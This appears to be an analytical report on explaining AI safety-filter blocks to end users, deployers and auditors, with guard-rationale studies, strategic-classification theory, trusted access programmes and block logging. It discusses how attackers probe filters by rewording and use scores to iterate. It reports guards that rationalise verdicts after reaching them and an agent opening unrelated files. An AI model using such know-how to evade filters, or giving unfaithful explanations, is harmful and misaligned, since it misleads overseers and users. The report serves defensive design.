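Rationales are hard to test mainly because a convincing one can be false. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to explain their guard's verdicts, and another language model judged 87.73% of its explanations for the largest guard acceptable. They then trained an explainer that could read the conversation but not the guard's internal states, and the judge still accepted 83.75%. Most of the apparent quality therefore came from guessing plausible reasons for a verdict from the text. When people reviewed 386 explanations, they agreed with the judge on acceptability about 95% of the time, so human reviewers might not notice the difference either. Liu and colleagues caution that a useful explanation "does not establish causal faithfulness".

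Other studies also measure something easier to assess than whether a guard's explanations are true. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) rates its guard's explanations by their similarity to another model's reasoning, with scores of 0.83 to 0.89. *AdaGuard* (2026) tests whether a guard reaches the right verdict and picks the right rule, but not whether its explanations are factually correct.

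Having a safety filter write its rationale before its verdict doesn't ensure that the rationale is the true reason. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) used a probe to track a reasoning guard's confidence that a text was harmful. That confidence was about 0.67 both near the start of the written reasoning and at the verdict. The reasoning seems to have justified a conclusion the guard had already reached.

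Training may encourage a safety filter to give reasons other than its true ones. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) gave a model the correct labels, asked it to write reasoning that supported them and told it not to mention that it had the labels. A filter trained on such examples learns to argue for a given answer.

A better test is to change the policy and see whether the verdict changes too. *LPG* (2026) took unsafe texts and removed only the rule that each one broke, which should have made the text acceptable. The verdict switched to safe in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and in 82% when that model reasoned first. It switched in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard. When the verdict didn't switch, the model apparently relied on something besides the rule it should have cited. The Qwen3-4B results suggest that reasoning can tie a verdict more closely to the policy.

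Sometimes the rationale openly contradicts the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that identify a danger in their reasoning and then allow the text, and others that find nothing wrong and then block it. The second kind would confuse the pharmacist, who would read that her question was an ordinary clinical one and that the filter had blocked it. Platforms can at least detect these conflicts automatically. Wang and colleagues reduced both kinds by training on examples they had filtered for consistency.

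OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can include invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. In one test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was correct 46.3% of the time. The test is demanding, and GPT-5 did slightly worse (43.2%), but a deployer shouldn't assume that a rationale names the right rule.

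### Whether a wrong reason is worse than none

A deployer that gets no reason knows it has to investigate. If the platform wrongly blames the pharmacist's wording, the deployer may spend a week rewriting prompts while its toxicology page keeps triggering the filter. The deployer may also unknowingly tell the pharmacist something false. On this view, platforms should state only what they know.

If the software blocked a request because the biology classifier's score passed its threshold, the platform knows that "our biology filter stopped this request" is true. The platform can also link to the rule that the filter enforces. Neither the statement nor the link depends on attribution or on a language model's account of itself, so the difficulty of explaining neural networks doesn't justify leaving them out.

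The message shouldn't say "Your request broke our biology rule," though. The filter can't establish that, and it would often be false because many blocked requests are harmless.

The category must also come from the step that caused the block. *Jev-Guard* (2026) records a case in which a guard gave a safety verdict and a policy label separately. An agent asked to keep analytics data for 90 days, which the policy allowed. When the researchers cut the limit to 30 days, the verdict correctly changed to unsafe, but the label still marked the request as compliant. If a platform adds labels in a separate step, the category is another prediction and may not be the reason for the block. Sometimes there is no category to report, as with Anthropic's null values.

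An uncertain reason can still be worth sending if the deployer can test it easily. If the platform names a passage as the likely trigger, the deployer can remove it and try again. Even if the platform were right only half the time, the deployer would find a passage whose removal lifts the block sooner than by trying passages at random. The deployer can't run a similar test on a rationale about dangerous intent. The platform should mark the named passage as an estimate. It also shouldn't count the deployer's retries as further suspicious activity, because the deployer could then lose its account for following the platform's advice.

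Platforms could also build filters that are easier to explain. *GateWatch* (2026) turns a classifier into a short logical rule that uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine patterns in the main model's activations. One such rule reached 95.49% accuracy, though the best ordinary probe was more accurate. The rule shows exactly which patterns produced a verdict. People still have to work out what each pattern means, but this is much less work than interpreting thousands of weights.

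### A model's account of its own refusal

When the main model refuses in its own words, the platform has no separate category or threshold to report, and the refusal text is the only stated reason. The model may not follow the rule that this text implies. For example, a model that refuses with "I can't help with requests about poisons" may still answer other requests about poisons.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could accurately describe which requests it refuses. The researchers asked Llama how it handled various kinds of sensitive request, then had another model write new requests that Llama would refuse if its descriptions were accurate. Llama refused only 36% of them. After the researchers trained it to give descriptions that matched its behaviour, the figure rose to 92%. A model's description of its refusals may therefore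 be inaccurate by default, but training can make it much more accurate.

Larger models are better at predicting whether they will refuse a request. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, and then gave them the same requests in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, and GPT-5.2 88.9% of the time. Accuracy across the four models fell to between 56% and 79% for requests that a model refused only some of the time, a group that could easily include legitimate questions about poisons. Gondil tested only whether models could predict a refusal, and a correct prediction doesn't show that a model knows why it refuses.

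Deployers should be especially wary of asking the main model to explain a classifier's block, because the classifier's score normally isn't in the main model's input. If the pharmacist asks the app why her last question failed, the model may generate a fluent answer about dangerous chemicals or a statement that nothing was blocked. The firm's software should answer her from the reason code, and even if there is no code, it shouldn't pass her question to the model.

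## How much detail helps evaders, and who can safely be told more

A reason accurate enough for the pharmacy firm to act on may also help an attacker. Someone who wants help making a poison can keep rewording a blocked request, and a reason could show them what to change. They need only one attempt to succeed, software can make thousands, and attackers can share what they learn. Without a reason, the pharmacist may lose a few minutes, while a successful attacker might kill many people. On this view, a platform should refuse to explain blocks in the most dangerous subjects, even if nearly everyone it blocks is innocent.

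McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five cases from a report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. These cases are good evidence that people try to evade safety filters, but much weaker evidence that explanations help them, because people can disguise a purpose without ever seeing a reason code.

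### When people adapt to a rule

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose students, but if parents knew this, they could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and may change their own features, at a cost. Contestant gains 1 if accepted and loses 1 if rejected, so they will make any change that gets them accepted and costs less than 2. Jury wants its decision to be correct for Contestant's original features.

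Jury can sometimes publish its rule and still judge everyone correctly. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 50 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04. A family will buy at most 49 books, for 1.96. If the school requires 100 books, families that own at least 51 can reach 100, and families that own 50 or fewer won't try. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, though families with 51 to 99 books have to buy some they don't need.

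This works only because books cost money. An attacker can reword a request with almost no effort, so a stricter threshold won't help much if the filter reacts mainly to wording. It helps more if the filter reacts to something the attacker can't give up. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews, where a spammer who removes the link to a malicious website also removes the point of the message. Similarly, someone who wants instructions for a weapon still needs the answer to contain them, however innocent the question looks. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds that classifiers that rely on features that cause the outcome can still perform well after people adapt, while features that merely accompany the outcome become less reliable.

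How risky it is to explain a filter therefore depends partly on how good the filter is. If replacing "poison" with "affect" gets a question through, the platform has a strong reason to hide that, but it has even more reason to fix the filter. Hardt and colleagues warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information can leak and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. They also accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well.

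Secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when people have to guess its rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. If the error rate is 12% when people guess and 8% when they know, secrecy adds four percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues found that the difference can be large, because qualified people guess wrongly, make the wrong changes and get rejected. The pharmacy firm would be in this position if it kept rewriting its instructions when the attached page was the problem. The difference can also be negative, which means secrecy makes the classifier more accurate.

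*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) is a later paper about people who know only a company's past rules. It assumes that each person responds to an average of those rules, with older ones counting for less. A number γ, between 0 and 1, is higher when people forget more slowly. In some situations, the company's worst-case number of mistakes is about 1/(1 − γ) times what it would be if the company published its rule, or about 10 times when γ is 0.9.

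These models leave out much of what makes weapons filters difficult. Shao and colleagues assume that the company learns the correct answer after every decision, but a platform rarely finds out what a blocked user intended. They also count every mistake equally, although wrongly answering one attacker could be far worse than blocking a thousand pharmacists, and they give each person only one try. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows that when a company chooses among rules at random, revealing the choice helps against people who want to be accepted, but hiding it helps against a pure adversary. The theory is enough to reject the claim that secrecy always protects a filter, but it doesn't establish that a platform can safely publish its biology classifier.

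Partial disclosure may be best. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) show that a company can help qualified people pass by revealing true but incomplete information about its rule, without giving unqualified people enough to do the same. For example, an employer might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover.

An example adapted from theirs shows why partial information can work better than full disclosure. Suppose two thirds of applicants are qualified, acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant loses 0.75 by imitating a qualified one. If the company publishes its rule, imitation always works, so every unqualified applicant does it and the company judges only two thirds of applicants correctly. Now suppose applicants know only that the company uses one of two rules, which they consider equally likely,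 and that the other rule would accept the unqualified and reject the qualified. Imitation then succeeds half the time, so its expected benefit is 0.5, which is less than the 0.75 lost. No one imitates, and the company judges everyone correctly.

The uncertainty protects the company only because a failed attempt is expensive. If imitation were free and applicants could try repeatedly, they would soon find out which rule applied. A platform that gives coarse reasons therefore also needs to limit how many times an attacker can try.

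### How much one answer can reveal

An attacker can learn at most log₂ N bits from one response with N possible values, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| What the platform returns | Possible values | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or not blocked | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of Anthropic's five categories, a null category, or not blocked | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| The same, plus which of three parts of the request probably caused the block | 19 | 4.2 bits |
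| Four categories, each at one of four severity levels, as Microsoft returns | 256 | 8 bits |
| A score with eight decimal places, as in Google's example | 100 million | About 27 bits |

A response provides its maximum information only if every possible value is equally likely. The hypothetical platform from earlier blocks about 1.1% of its requests, so learning whether it blocked an ordinary request provides only about 0.09 bits on average. An attacker can learn more by choosing requests that the filter is about as likely to block as to allow, so a platform should plan for the maximum.

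The limit applies to each response, but an attacker can collect many responses. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry up to 1,000 bits, and 357 answers that include Anthropic's categories could carry as much. If a platform adds the categories but allows only a third as many attempts, the maximum an attacker can learn falls slightly.

Bits measure how much a response could distinguish, not how useful it is to an attacker. A random 128-bit request ID has far more bits than anything in the table, yet it tells an attacker nothing about the filter. Identifying one of 64 passages in a document takes only 6 bits, fewer than Microsoft's severity levels, but it could show an attacker exactly what to change. Precise scores are also risky because they can change while the decision stays the same. An attacker whose edited request is blocked again can tell from the score whether the edit helped, which a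 yes-or-no answer wouldn't reveal.

By the same reasoning, coarse categories are fairly safe. Someone who has just asked for help with a toxin learns almost nothing from a `bio` code. The pharmacy firm learns more, because its request also contained standing instructions and a database page, either of which could have triggered any of the filters. Most of the firm's uses for the category, such as choosing a message for the pharmacist, would be of little help to an attacker. Unexpected categories are riskier. If a harmless encoded string triggers a weapons filter, both the software firm and an attacker learn something about how the filter works.

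A visible block also reveals the first bit of information before the platform explains anything. A platform can avoid this only by hiding the block, as Anthropic did with its first safeguard on frontier AI work in Fable 5. Once the block is visible, reporting a category adds at most 2.6 bits, because there are six possible values (Anthropic's five categories and null). The choice between a bare refusal and a category therefore matters much less than the choice between a category and a precise score.

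### Charging for refusals

Anthropic already charges for some requests that a classifier refuses before the model writes anything. It charges when the category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`, but not when it is `cyber`, `general_harms` or null. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale, and it applies them only in categories where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026. Refused requests also count against the customer's rate limits, whether or not Anthropic charges for them.

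The charge is probably a weak deterrent for a determined attacker. If each refused request cost one cent, 10,000 attempts would cost $100. A government or a wealthy criminal group could easily pay that, although a payment method might help the platform link the attempts. Limits on attempts and account bans are likely to matter more.

Honest customers could pay most of the charges for blocked requests. At the hypothetical platform, about 91% of blocked requests are legitimate. At one cent each, these would cost customers $99.90 per million requests, compared with $9.50 for the harmful ones. Anthropic tries to avoid this by exempting the categories with more false positives. But at least in its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic doesn't count intentional blocks as false positives. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that Fable models will continue to block professional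 biology and drug development queries. A biologist can therefore be charged for a legitimate request that was refused, even though Anthropic's measured volume of false positives is low.

If the biologist has set up a fallback, she pays for the refused request as well as the second model's answer. A fairer system would refund the charge when the platform confirms that the request was legitimate, or charge for refusals only after several in a short time. Either would still make large-scale probing more expensive.

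### What banks may tell suspected criminals

Banking has a much stricter limit on explanations. US banks report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. Under the law in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), a bank may not "notify any person involved in the transaction that the transaction has been reported". FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited*, which covers money transmitters and similar businesses, extends the ban to any information that would reveal a report. A customer who knew about the report could move the money or destroy evidence.

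Banks weren't sure how much else they had to hide. In June 2025 three banking regulators asked the public how to reduce payment fraud, especially with cheques. Respondents wanted to know how banks could explain a fraud investigation or a closed account without breaking the secrecy rule, according to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026). (A SAR is a suspicious activity report.)

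In September 2026, FinCEN and four other agencies distinguished between disclosing a suspicious activity report and disclosing the facts behind it. A bank generally can't reveal that it filed a report, but it can tell a customer that it suspects a particular transaction is fraudulent, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* (2026) explains. It can also ask about the purpose of a payment. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers Five Agencies Clarify What SAR Confidentiality Actually Prohibits* (2026) adds that a bank can say a delay, restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity.

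A platform could likewise tell a deployer that it suspended the account over suspected hacking, but not disclose any report to the police. The banking rules also show why a security exception should include examples of what a company may still disclose. Without them, a cautious company may say nothing, even when the law requires secrecy about only one fact.

Still, the agencies permit these explanations but don't require them. NCUA's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality* creates no new requirements, so a bank can remain silent. The secrecy also protects a particular investigation, whereas a platform mostly wants to protect a filter that it will use on millions of other requests. The security exceptions in EU and California law, which allow a company to withhold harmful details and disclose the rest, are more relevant precedents for protecting a filter.

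### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

A platform can also give different people different amounts of detail. OpenAI and Anthropic already vet some customers through trusted access programmes, which give them fewer blocks or more capable models. These programmes exist because the purpose of a request is often unclear from its wording. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to break into it.

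| Programme | Who can apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive security work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, and a specialised security model |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Use of its main models for approved biology work |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Fewer blocks on work such as malware analysis |
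| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Fewer blocks on authorised break-in tests |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Fewer blocks on tests of critical systems such as power grids |

The checks are fairly demanding. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check, according to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a target of two days for decisions on Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though Red Team reviews currently take longer. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

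OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to verify its identity and describe research that fits its mission. Under the terms, the organisation must have controls against misuse by its own staff, report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and cover certain claims against OpenAI if someone uses its credentials to break the terms. OpenAI can end access "in its sole discretion".

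Approval doesn't remove every block. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users, and only Red access reduces refusals on that model. Anthropic forbids some work at every level, including denial-of-service attacks and extortion. Both companies also leave the benefits of approval off by default on some products, so an approved user may stay blocked until an administrator turns them on.

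Neither company promises approved users a fuller explanation when a block happens. Anthropic (2026) came closest when it told an approved customer in a September email that they could submit a suspected false positive through a special form, and that staff would "review the specific block". OpenAI sends approved customers to ordinary support. If an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some Blue users' access because of its own technical error. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

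The programmes could let platforms explain blocks in more detail, because vetting changes who is likely to read the explanations. At the hypothetical platform, one in 1,000 requests is harmful, compared with about 9% of blocked requests. If vetted customers sent only one harmful request in 100,000 and the filter worked equally well on them, only about 0.1% of their blocked requests would be harmful, so few detailed explanations would reach attackers.

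However, vetting a deployer doesn't vet its end users. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from people who can direct a model themselves, and that the risk is much lower when people receive only a specific result, such as a software patch. This is why both companies restrict what approved customers can sell. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use and has a separate partner programme for services to outside customers. Anthropic accepts applications for services that give customers only finished work, and for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

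The pharmacy app is that kind of product, so even if Anthropic offered the same arrangement for biology, the firm couldn't use it to answer pharmacists' questions. Trusted access currently helps businesses that use a model themselves much more than deployers that build products for other people.

### One block explained to four recipients

Suppose a platform called Example AI blocks the pharmacist's question about insecticides. The app had attached a toxicology page with a table of lethal doses, and the request scored 0.78 against a threshold of 0.70. When Example AI removes the table and runs the filter again, the request scores 0.66. The platform could safely give each recipient a different amount of this information.

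The pharmacist needs to know what to do next, and the firm writes her message:

> An automatic safety filter stopped this question. A reference page our app attached may be the cause, so rewording is unlikely to help. If a patient is waiting, please call the poison centre. To report a mistake, quote 8c41.

An ordinary deployer has an account but hasn't passed any special checks, so an attacker could be one. It gets a category and a broad location:

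> Request 8c41 was declined before the model produced any output. The category is biology, and the likely source is the attached file. Retrying on this model is unlikely to help, but another permitted model is available. You can report a mistake by quoting the request ID.

Naming which of three possible locations triggered the filter adds at most 1.6 bits of information, which seems worthwhile because it would save an honest firm a lot of searching. An attacker usually wrote every part of the request and could already test the parts separately. A platform might still leave the location out for its most dangerous categories.

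A vetted deployer could also receive the passage:

> Our tests suggest that the table of lethal doses on the attached page caused this block. The score was slightly above the threshold. We do not intend to block clinical toxicology for your approved use. A retry without the table will not count against your account. We ask that you not show this message to end users.

The firm should have an employee read the platform's message before it changes the app. If the firm's software automatically removed the passage the platform named and resubmitted the request, it would edit an attacker's request for him even if he never saw the message.

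An outside auditor doesn't need to get a request through the filter, so the platform can disclose far more:

> Version 12 of the biology filter gave the request a score of 0.78, above the threshold of 0.70. Without the table, the score was 0.66. We attach the request with patient details removed, the messages sent to the deployer and the end user, and random samples of 400 blocked and 400 allowed requests.

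The auditor can check things that no deployer can see. If about 9% of the platform's blocked requests are harmful, a sample of 400 should let the auditor estimate that share to within about three percentage points. The auditor can also check whether the table caused the block and whether the shorter messages were true. The platform can give the pharmacist less detail than the auditor, but it shouldn't give her a different reason. If it had blamed her wording, the auditor would have evidence that this was false.

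Under this arrangement, a thief who stole a vetted deployer's credentials could read the detailed reasons sent to that deployer, and an auditor would hold sensitive requests from many customers. A platform can limit these risks by sending the named passage only to a restricted staff account and letting the auditor examine the records on the platform's systems.

### People who cannot qualify

Small firms and independent researchers may have good reasons for a blocked request and no way to prove them. Biology is the harder case because OpenAI's programme accepts only organisations. In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan writes that their university has no institutional account, so they pay for their own. OpenAI blocked a question about whether infected cells become more or less acidic as a virus multiplies. Another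 researcher couldn't get a finished manuscript proofread.

A PhD student in the US, whose department pays for a personal account, reports being limited in about half of their work. The student proposes checking identity, academic records and publications yearly so that individuals could qualify too. The people in the thread chose to complain and nobody has verified their claims, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and it offers special access only to select institutions with service agreements. In *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI announces that its specialised biology model is now available worldwide, again to eligible organisations.

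Anthropic could use a credential check it already runs to decide who gets a more detailed explanation of a block. It is offering 10,000 free or discounted places to research groups, and the head of each group must prove their position at an academic or nonprofit institution. Members who work in biology or chemistry still get only the less capable Opus models. Anthropic and the US government have enrolled the first participants in a separate programme for life scientists. Anthropic reasonably doesn't lift its biology blocks for everyone who passes the first check, because a university post is weak evidence that someone's research is safe. But explaining a block in more detail is much less risky than giving someone unrestricted access to the model.

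Security researchers have better options. Individuals can apply for both companies' basic programmes, and Anthropic lets a small testing firm qualify for Red Team Access without a major accreditation. The firm must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, supply recent evidence of its work and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, which excludes consultants who work alone.

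Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation may be refused because of the legal environment it operates in, since a government might force it to hand over access. In June 2026 the US government went further and approved individual customers for new models. OpenAI complied, but said such a process should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

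If platforms gave reasons only to vetted customers, the people who can't qualify would get more blocks and less help with them. They also have fewer ways to work out the cause. A large company can pay for tests or ask its account manager, while an independent researcher may have nobody to ask. In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had less information to help them guess the rule.

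Platforms should therefore show the passage that probably triggered the block, or a score, only to deployers with trusted access, and give every deployer the category, the stage of the block and a request ID. They could also accept more kinds of proof for trusted access, such as a pharmacist's professional licence or a reference from a journal editor. Checking these would cost money and require people to hand over more personal information, and some attackers would pass. But an attacker with a borrowed licence would gain only a better explanation, and the platform could still block the request.

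## What a block log should record and who should keep it

An auditor can check a block only if someone has kept a record of it. The message a platform returns when it blocks a request is meant to help the pharmacist or her app decide what to do next, and it is soon lost if the app doesn't save it. A block log is for people who need to explain blocks later, such as an engineer who finds that blocks have doubled, or an employer who has to explain why a hiring tool rejected three microbiologists. They need details that the message usually leaves out, such as the filter's version, and some that don't exist yet when the block happens, such as the result of an appeal.

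### What deployers can store now

The cloud platforms offer counts of blocks and records of individual requests. The counts are easier to get.

Amazon counts how often a guardrail intervenes. Deployers can split that count by policy type, by input or output, and by guardrail version, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics*. The version number covers only the deployer's guardrail settings, not the AWS models behind them. AWS updates those models automatically, so blocks could rise while the version number stays the same.

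Records of individual requests take more work to collect. Amazon's invocation logging is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Once a deployer turns it on, Amazon stores the time, the request ID, the model, the caller, and the full prompt and answer. The deployer can add its own tags, such as a case number, but the log has no separate field for a safety block. The log also omits calls made through some of Amazon's newer endpoints.

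CloudTrail, another AWS service, records guardrail checks only if the deployer configures it to, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. To keep the guardrail's detailed trace, a deployer can write code that copies it from each response into a log. AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch* gives sample code and shows how to search the log by category.

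Microsoft counts how many requests its filter checks, flags and blocks each minute, and calculates the block rate. A deployer can split the blocks by category and model version. A separate view lists potentially abusive users, but it works only if the deployer sends user information with its requests, according to Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*. The counts are good for spotting trends, but from them the employer might learn only that the filter blocked three applications, not whose they were.

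Google Cloud can save full requests and responses to a database table, so the table should include any block code that Google returned. The deployer has to turn this on and can log only a sample to save money. Sampling is a poor choice for tracing blocks, because if the hiring tool logged 10% of its requests, there would be a 73% chance that the log contained none of the three blocked applications. Google also doesn't log very large requests, and for Claude models it can log only requests sent to a regional endpoint. The table has a column for the model version, but for Gemini models it often contains just "default".

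A deployer that buys directly from Anthropic can build its own log from the request ID and the refusal fields in each response. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, planned a similar log for Google's older code models. It had noticed that a content filter was blocking some code suggestions, but didn't know how many. GitLab's *Track if responses from Vertex models are blocked by content filter* describes a plan to add a counter and a log entry for each block. A deployer can log the reason for a block only if the platform sends it. The sample entry in GitLab's *Log safety attributes from Vertex AI* marks a suggestion as blocked but has an empty list of categories.

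### OpenAI's safety alerts

OpenAI lets deployers retrieve a record of some safety events afterwards. These records come from its misalignment monitoring of agents.

For API customers, the monitoring covers only the Responses interface. Even there, OpenAI can stop a conversation only if the app uses persisted reasoning (which carries the model's reasoning from one call to the next), a WebSocket (a connection that stays open) or OpenAI's own method of shortening long conversations. Otherwise, OpenAI can send an alert but won't stop the conversation automatically.

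Suppose the pharmacy firm's agent is deleting duplicate patient records and opens unrelated files. If OpenAI stops the next request before streaming begins, the app receives a 403 error with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. If the firm has subscribed to these alerts, OpenAI also sends a webhook, an automatic message to a server the firm runs. The webhook contains an alert ID but no details of what happened, so the firm's software then has to retrieve the alert using a key with permission to read it.

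According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, the record includes the model's name, the request and response IDs, an error type, a reason, and a field called `request_paused`.

For the patient files, the error type would probably be `potentially_unintended_data_access`. The other possible types are unintended data transfer, unintended destructive activity and `other`. The `reason` is only a readable version of the error type. It is null for requests under zero data retention, but the documentation doesn't list the error type as nullable, so those customers should still receive the type and lose very little.

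A `request_paused` value of `true` means that OpenAI registered a block, but it doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. The firm still has to check what the agent did to the patient records.

The alert doesn't identify the end user or the action that caused concern. To find them, the firm has to look up the request and response IDs in its own records, so the alert is of little use to a firm that kept none. OpenAI advises deployers to preserve those IDs and the agent's tool calls. In its own apps, OpenAI instead tells users to open "Review findings" and read the full explanation. It sometimes lets them continue the conversation, but a conversation stopped through the API can't be resumed.

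A company can also miss alerts if it doesn't set up a webhook for each API project and another for staff who use ChatGPT or Codex through a company workspace. If a record is missing or incomplete, a request for it can return a "not found" error. OpenAI warns that the alerts "do not provide a complete audit history", so the company should save each one when it arrives. It also needs a separate log for ordinary biology and cybersecurity blocks, because the three named error types cover only an agent's actions.

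### Logging duties under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people notice when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and help its provider and the organisation using it monitor how it works.

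The Act specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Other providers have to decide for themselves which events are relevant.

artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Article 19, which requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer with a hiring tool.

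These duties do not apply yet. Like the other high-risk rules, they start in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, they start on 2 August 2028, according to EUR-Lex. Some pages about the Act still give the old date of August 2026.

The rules don't directly apply to the safety filter on a general-purpose model, because neither the model nor its filter is a high-risk system in itself. They may still apply indirectly. If a hiring tool scores an applicant zero because a filter blocked the CV, the tool has malfunctioned in a way that could harm someone, so it should be able to log the event. But the tool's provider and the employer have to keep only the logs they control, which don't include the platform's classifier records. This probably means the employer must keep proof that no assessment came back, while the platform may delete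 its record of why the filter blocked the CV.

The amendments let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order a company to keep data the Office needs to check compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a platform's own chatbot. An order can't restore a record the platform has already deleted.

### A minimal log record

A useful record can be short. This one describes Example AI's block of the pharmacist's question. The user code and appeal result are invented.

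| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42 | What else changed around then? |
| Request ID | 8c41 | Which case did the block affect? |
| Model and filter version | Example Model 5, biology filter 12 | Did the platform change something? |
| Layer | Fixed classifier, on the input | Who can correct it? |
| Reason code | `bio` | Which rule was the filter enforcing? |
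| Action | Declined before any output | Did the model do part of the work? |
| Fallback model | None | Did another model write the answer? |
| Safety identifier | `u_7f3` | Is one person triggering the filter, or many? |
| Appeal result | Reversed on 16 September | Was the block a mistake? |

The platform has to supply the filter version, because the deployer has no other way to learn it. None of the logs and alerts described above has a field for the version of a fixed classifier. The deployer supplies the safety identifier and can match it to a person, which the platform usually can't. If the deployer buys through a reseller, the record needs request IDs from both the reseller and the platform.

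The result of an appeal arrives days after the block, so the platform should add it as a new entry and leave the original entry unchanged. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the platform had changed its reason for the block after a complaint. The log's action field also needs a value for requests that went through unchecked because the filter was down.

Storage costs are no reason to leave anything out. At 500 bytes per record, the 10,940 blocks per million requests in the earlier example would take up about 5.5 megabytes.

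### Diagnosing a rise in blocks

Suppose Example AI replaces version 12 of its biology filter with version 13 on a Monday without announcing it. By the end of the week, the pharmacy firm has received almost three times as many complaints about blocked questions as usual. The firm compares its logs for the weeks before and after that Monday.

| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 50,000 | 50,000 |
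| All blocks | 400 | 1,150 |
| Blocks by the firm's own guardrail | 150 | 150 |
| Blocks by the biology filter | 250 | 1,000 |
| End users with at least one biology block | 210 | 790 |

Traffic was the same in both weeks, so the block rate rose from 0.8% to 2.3%. A log containing only blocks could not have shown this. The layer field rules out the firm's own guardrail as the cause. The safety identifiers make a single attacker unlikely, because the number of affected users rose almost as fast as the number of blocks. If one identifier had accounted for 700 of the new blocks, the firm should have investigated that user first.

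The firm can then see from the times and filter versions that the rise began when version 13 appeared. Without the version field, it might have blamed its own latest release and spent the week undoing it.

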